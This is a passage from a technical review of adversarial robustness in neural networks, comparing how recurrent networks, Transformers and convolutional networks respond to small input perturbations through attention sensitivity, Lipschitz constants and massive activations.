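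The available scores don't support the filtering explanation. In Galib and Bashyal's brain-signal tests, the plain recurrent network lost less accuracy than the GRU or the LSTM, although the attack budgets differed between models. The LSTM used by Raj and colleagues can't test the explanation because it processes only a single step. A proper test would remove one gate at a time from a network that reads real sequences, then attack each version with the same budget.

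### How far does one changed word spread?

Hsieh and colleagues give a theoretical reason why attention might limit the damage from one changed word. In a plain recurrent network, a change to word j alters the state at j and every later state. In a self-attention layer, the score between words i and k is

sᵢₖ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xₖ

where xᵢ and xₖ are the words' embeddings, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. If an attacker changes only xⱼ, by Δx, then every other word i keeps all its scores except the one with j. That score changes by

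xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx

The change in each attention score is the dot product of xᵢ with a vector that is the same for all i. The change is large only for embeddings that point in a similar or opposite direction to this vector. If the embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the average size of the change is at most Cδ/√d, where δ is the largest allowed length of Δx and C is the product of the norms of W_Q and W_K. With d = 768, C = 1 and δ = 1, this limit is 0.036, so most scores would change very little.

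The argument depends on C being small. Lovisotto and colleagues measured a stretching factor of 61 for the product of these matrices in the first layer of a trained ViT-B, so C must be at least 61. At C = 61, the limit rises to 2.2. If a word divides its attention equally among 20 words, raising one score by 2.2 increases that word's share from 5% to 32%. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees a small effect, although 2.2 is an upper limit rather than a typical change, and the example applies a theorem about text to an image model's matrices.

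The theorem also assumes that embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of trained embeddings. It covers only the attention scores in one layer with one head. Changing a word also changes its query, which can alter all of its scores, and its value, which enters the output of every word that attends to it. In a recurrent model, by contrast, a change to a state may fade within a few steps, in which case the number of altered states overstates the damage.

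Hsieh and colleagues also measured the spread directly. In BERT, the change was concentrated on a few words after the first attention layer and gradually spread to the whole sentence in later layers. In the LSTM, it affected more of the sentence. They calculated the relative change in the embeddings as

‖z − z′‖ / ‖z‖

where z and z′ are the embeddings before and after a one-word attack. It averaged 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.56 for BERT.

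These averages are consistent with BERT's lower attack success rates, but they do not show that attention is the cause. The attack chose different words for each model, and human raters agreed with the original label less often on the LSTM's adversarial examples. The LSTM's embeddings may have moved further partly because the attacks on it changed the meaning more. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, although pretraining made little difference under this attack.

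Translation models show a similar pattern under a simpler change, one common spelling mistake in each sentence. Measured against a reference translation, an LSTM's BLEU score fell by 46%, from 25.1 to 13.4, and a Transformer's fell by 25%, from 34.9 to 26.0. The models may have been trained on different data, so this is again a correlation.

### Attention has no global limit on its sensitivity

The argument about one changed word averages over random directions, but an attacker looks for the worst direction. The Lipschitz constant describes that worst case. It is the smallest number K such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. For a fully connected or convolutional network with ReLUs, K is at most the product of the layers' norms, which is 1,024 for ten layers with a norm of 2 each.

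*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves that there is no limit on how fast the output of dot-product attention can change with its inputs if those inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses a token whose value is zero. Its scores with all tokens are zero, so it attends equally to all of them and its output is their average. How fast this output changes as the token moves away from zero depends on the variance of all the tokens.

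For example, suppose self-attention is applied to three one-dimensional tokens with values 0, 10 and −10, and all learned weights are 1. The first token's output is 0. Raising that token to 0.01 changes its scores with the other two to 0.1 and −0.1, and its output rises to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, the same change raises the output to about 58. The ratio of output change to input change grows without bound as the other tokens get larger.

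Attention does have a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range, and the constant depends on that range. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that, of several published upper limits on this constant, one is tighter than another by a factor of about √n for a sequence of n tokens. For an image split into 196 patches, that is a factor of about 14, so at least the looser limit is far above the true constant.

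The theorem is compatible with the argument of Hsieh and colleagues, because a function's output can change little under most input changes and a great deal under a few. But the theorem doesn't establish which family loses more accuracy, because a finite Lipschitz constant can be large enough to permit any drop. A trained ResNet-50 has a finite constant, yet it kept less accuracy than DeiT-S in the matched test by Bai and colleagues at a perturbation limit of 0.001.

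The same paper also proposes a form of attention with a global limit, which makes a controlled test possible. This attention replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix for both. In the L-infinity norm, its limit grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the sequence length. The paper tests the layer in a character-level language model, but it measures the quality and stability of training rather than resistance to attack. Training two Transformers that differ only in their attention, then attacking both, would show whether the missing limit matters.

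### Massive activations

The most direct intervention on trained Transformers involves massive activations, a few values inside a network that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in large language models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) argues that massive activations simplify a network's behaviour around each input.

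A ReLU unit switches on or off where w · x + b = 0, with w its weights and b its bias. The distance from a representation x to this boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

For a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and no bias, the point (0.1, −0.05) lies 0.02 from the boundary, so a tiny change can switch the unit. If the first value is 100 instead, the distance is about 60. One huge value can therefore move a representation away from the boundaries of many units at once, if each unit gives it enough weight. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the value to later layers. Fahradyan and colleagues prove a version of this for fully connected residual networks, but not for networks with attention or normalisation.

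Moving these boundaries farther away removes one way for the output to change quickly, but it is not enough to make a network robust. The network is still linear between boundaries, and the attack on a linear model with 1,000 inputs works without any such boundary. Robustness also depends on the slope within the linear region and on the margin between classes.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the effect by setting the largest activations in three trained models to zero and comparing this with zeroing the same number of random ones. They zeroed four activations in a small Vision Transformer, four in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and six in the language model Pythia 160M. Attacks on the language models changed the token embeddings rather than the text. "Unchanged" is the share of predictions that the attack did not alter, whether or not they were correct. "Boundaries" is the number of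 switching boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of the input.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Unchanged | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| Vision Transformer | Largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| Vision Transformer | Random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT | Largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
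| GPT | Random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | Random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations lowers the share of unchanged predictions by 18 points in the Vision Transformer and 57 points in the GPT, while removing random ones lowers it by about 1 and 2 points. The number of nearby boundaries rises, as the theory predicts. This controlled change shows that these trained models depend on a few activations for much of their stability.

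This result is weaker evidence that the massive activations made the models robust in the first place. Removing them also lowers clean accuracy, by 12 points in the Vision Transformer and 37 in the GPT, and a damaged model may change its predictions more easily for many reasons. Removing a random activation is also a mild comparison, because a random activation is usually thousands of times smaller. Earlier work that Fahradyan and colleagues cite found that setting massive activations to their average value hardly affected performance. Attacking models altered this way would separate the effect of a large constant value from the damage done by removing it.

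The remaining evidence is a correlation during training, when massive activations grew as accuracy under AutoAttack rose and the number of nearby boundaries fell. This happened in Vision Transformers, GPT, Pythia, a fully connected residual network and ResNet18, which is convolutional. The largest activations were about 15,000 in ResNet18, 6,000 in GPT and 2,000 in a Vision Transformer. Massive activations are therefore not unique to models with attention, and their size alone can't explain why some Transformers lose less accuracy than ResNets.

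Residual connections matter more for the spread of massive activations. In a fully connected network without residual connections, these activations appeared in the first layer and then faded. But image models with residual connections aren't consistently more robust, since VGG16, which has none, kept slightly more accuracy than a ResNet-50 variant in tests by Shao and colleagues.

Two findings about longer training seem to conflict. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training past the lowest loss made their convolutional networks much more vulnerable, but Fahradyan and colleagues saw robustness appear long after clean accuracy had levelled off. Batch normalisation may explain the difference. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it after every convolution, while Fahradyan and colleagues removed it from ResNet18 because earlier work had found that it prevents this late gain. Most of the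 ResNets compared with Vision Transformers use batch normalisation, so they may not show the same gain.
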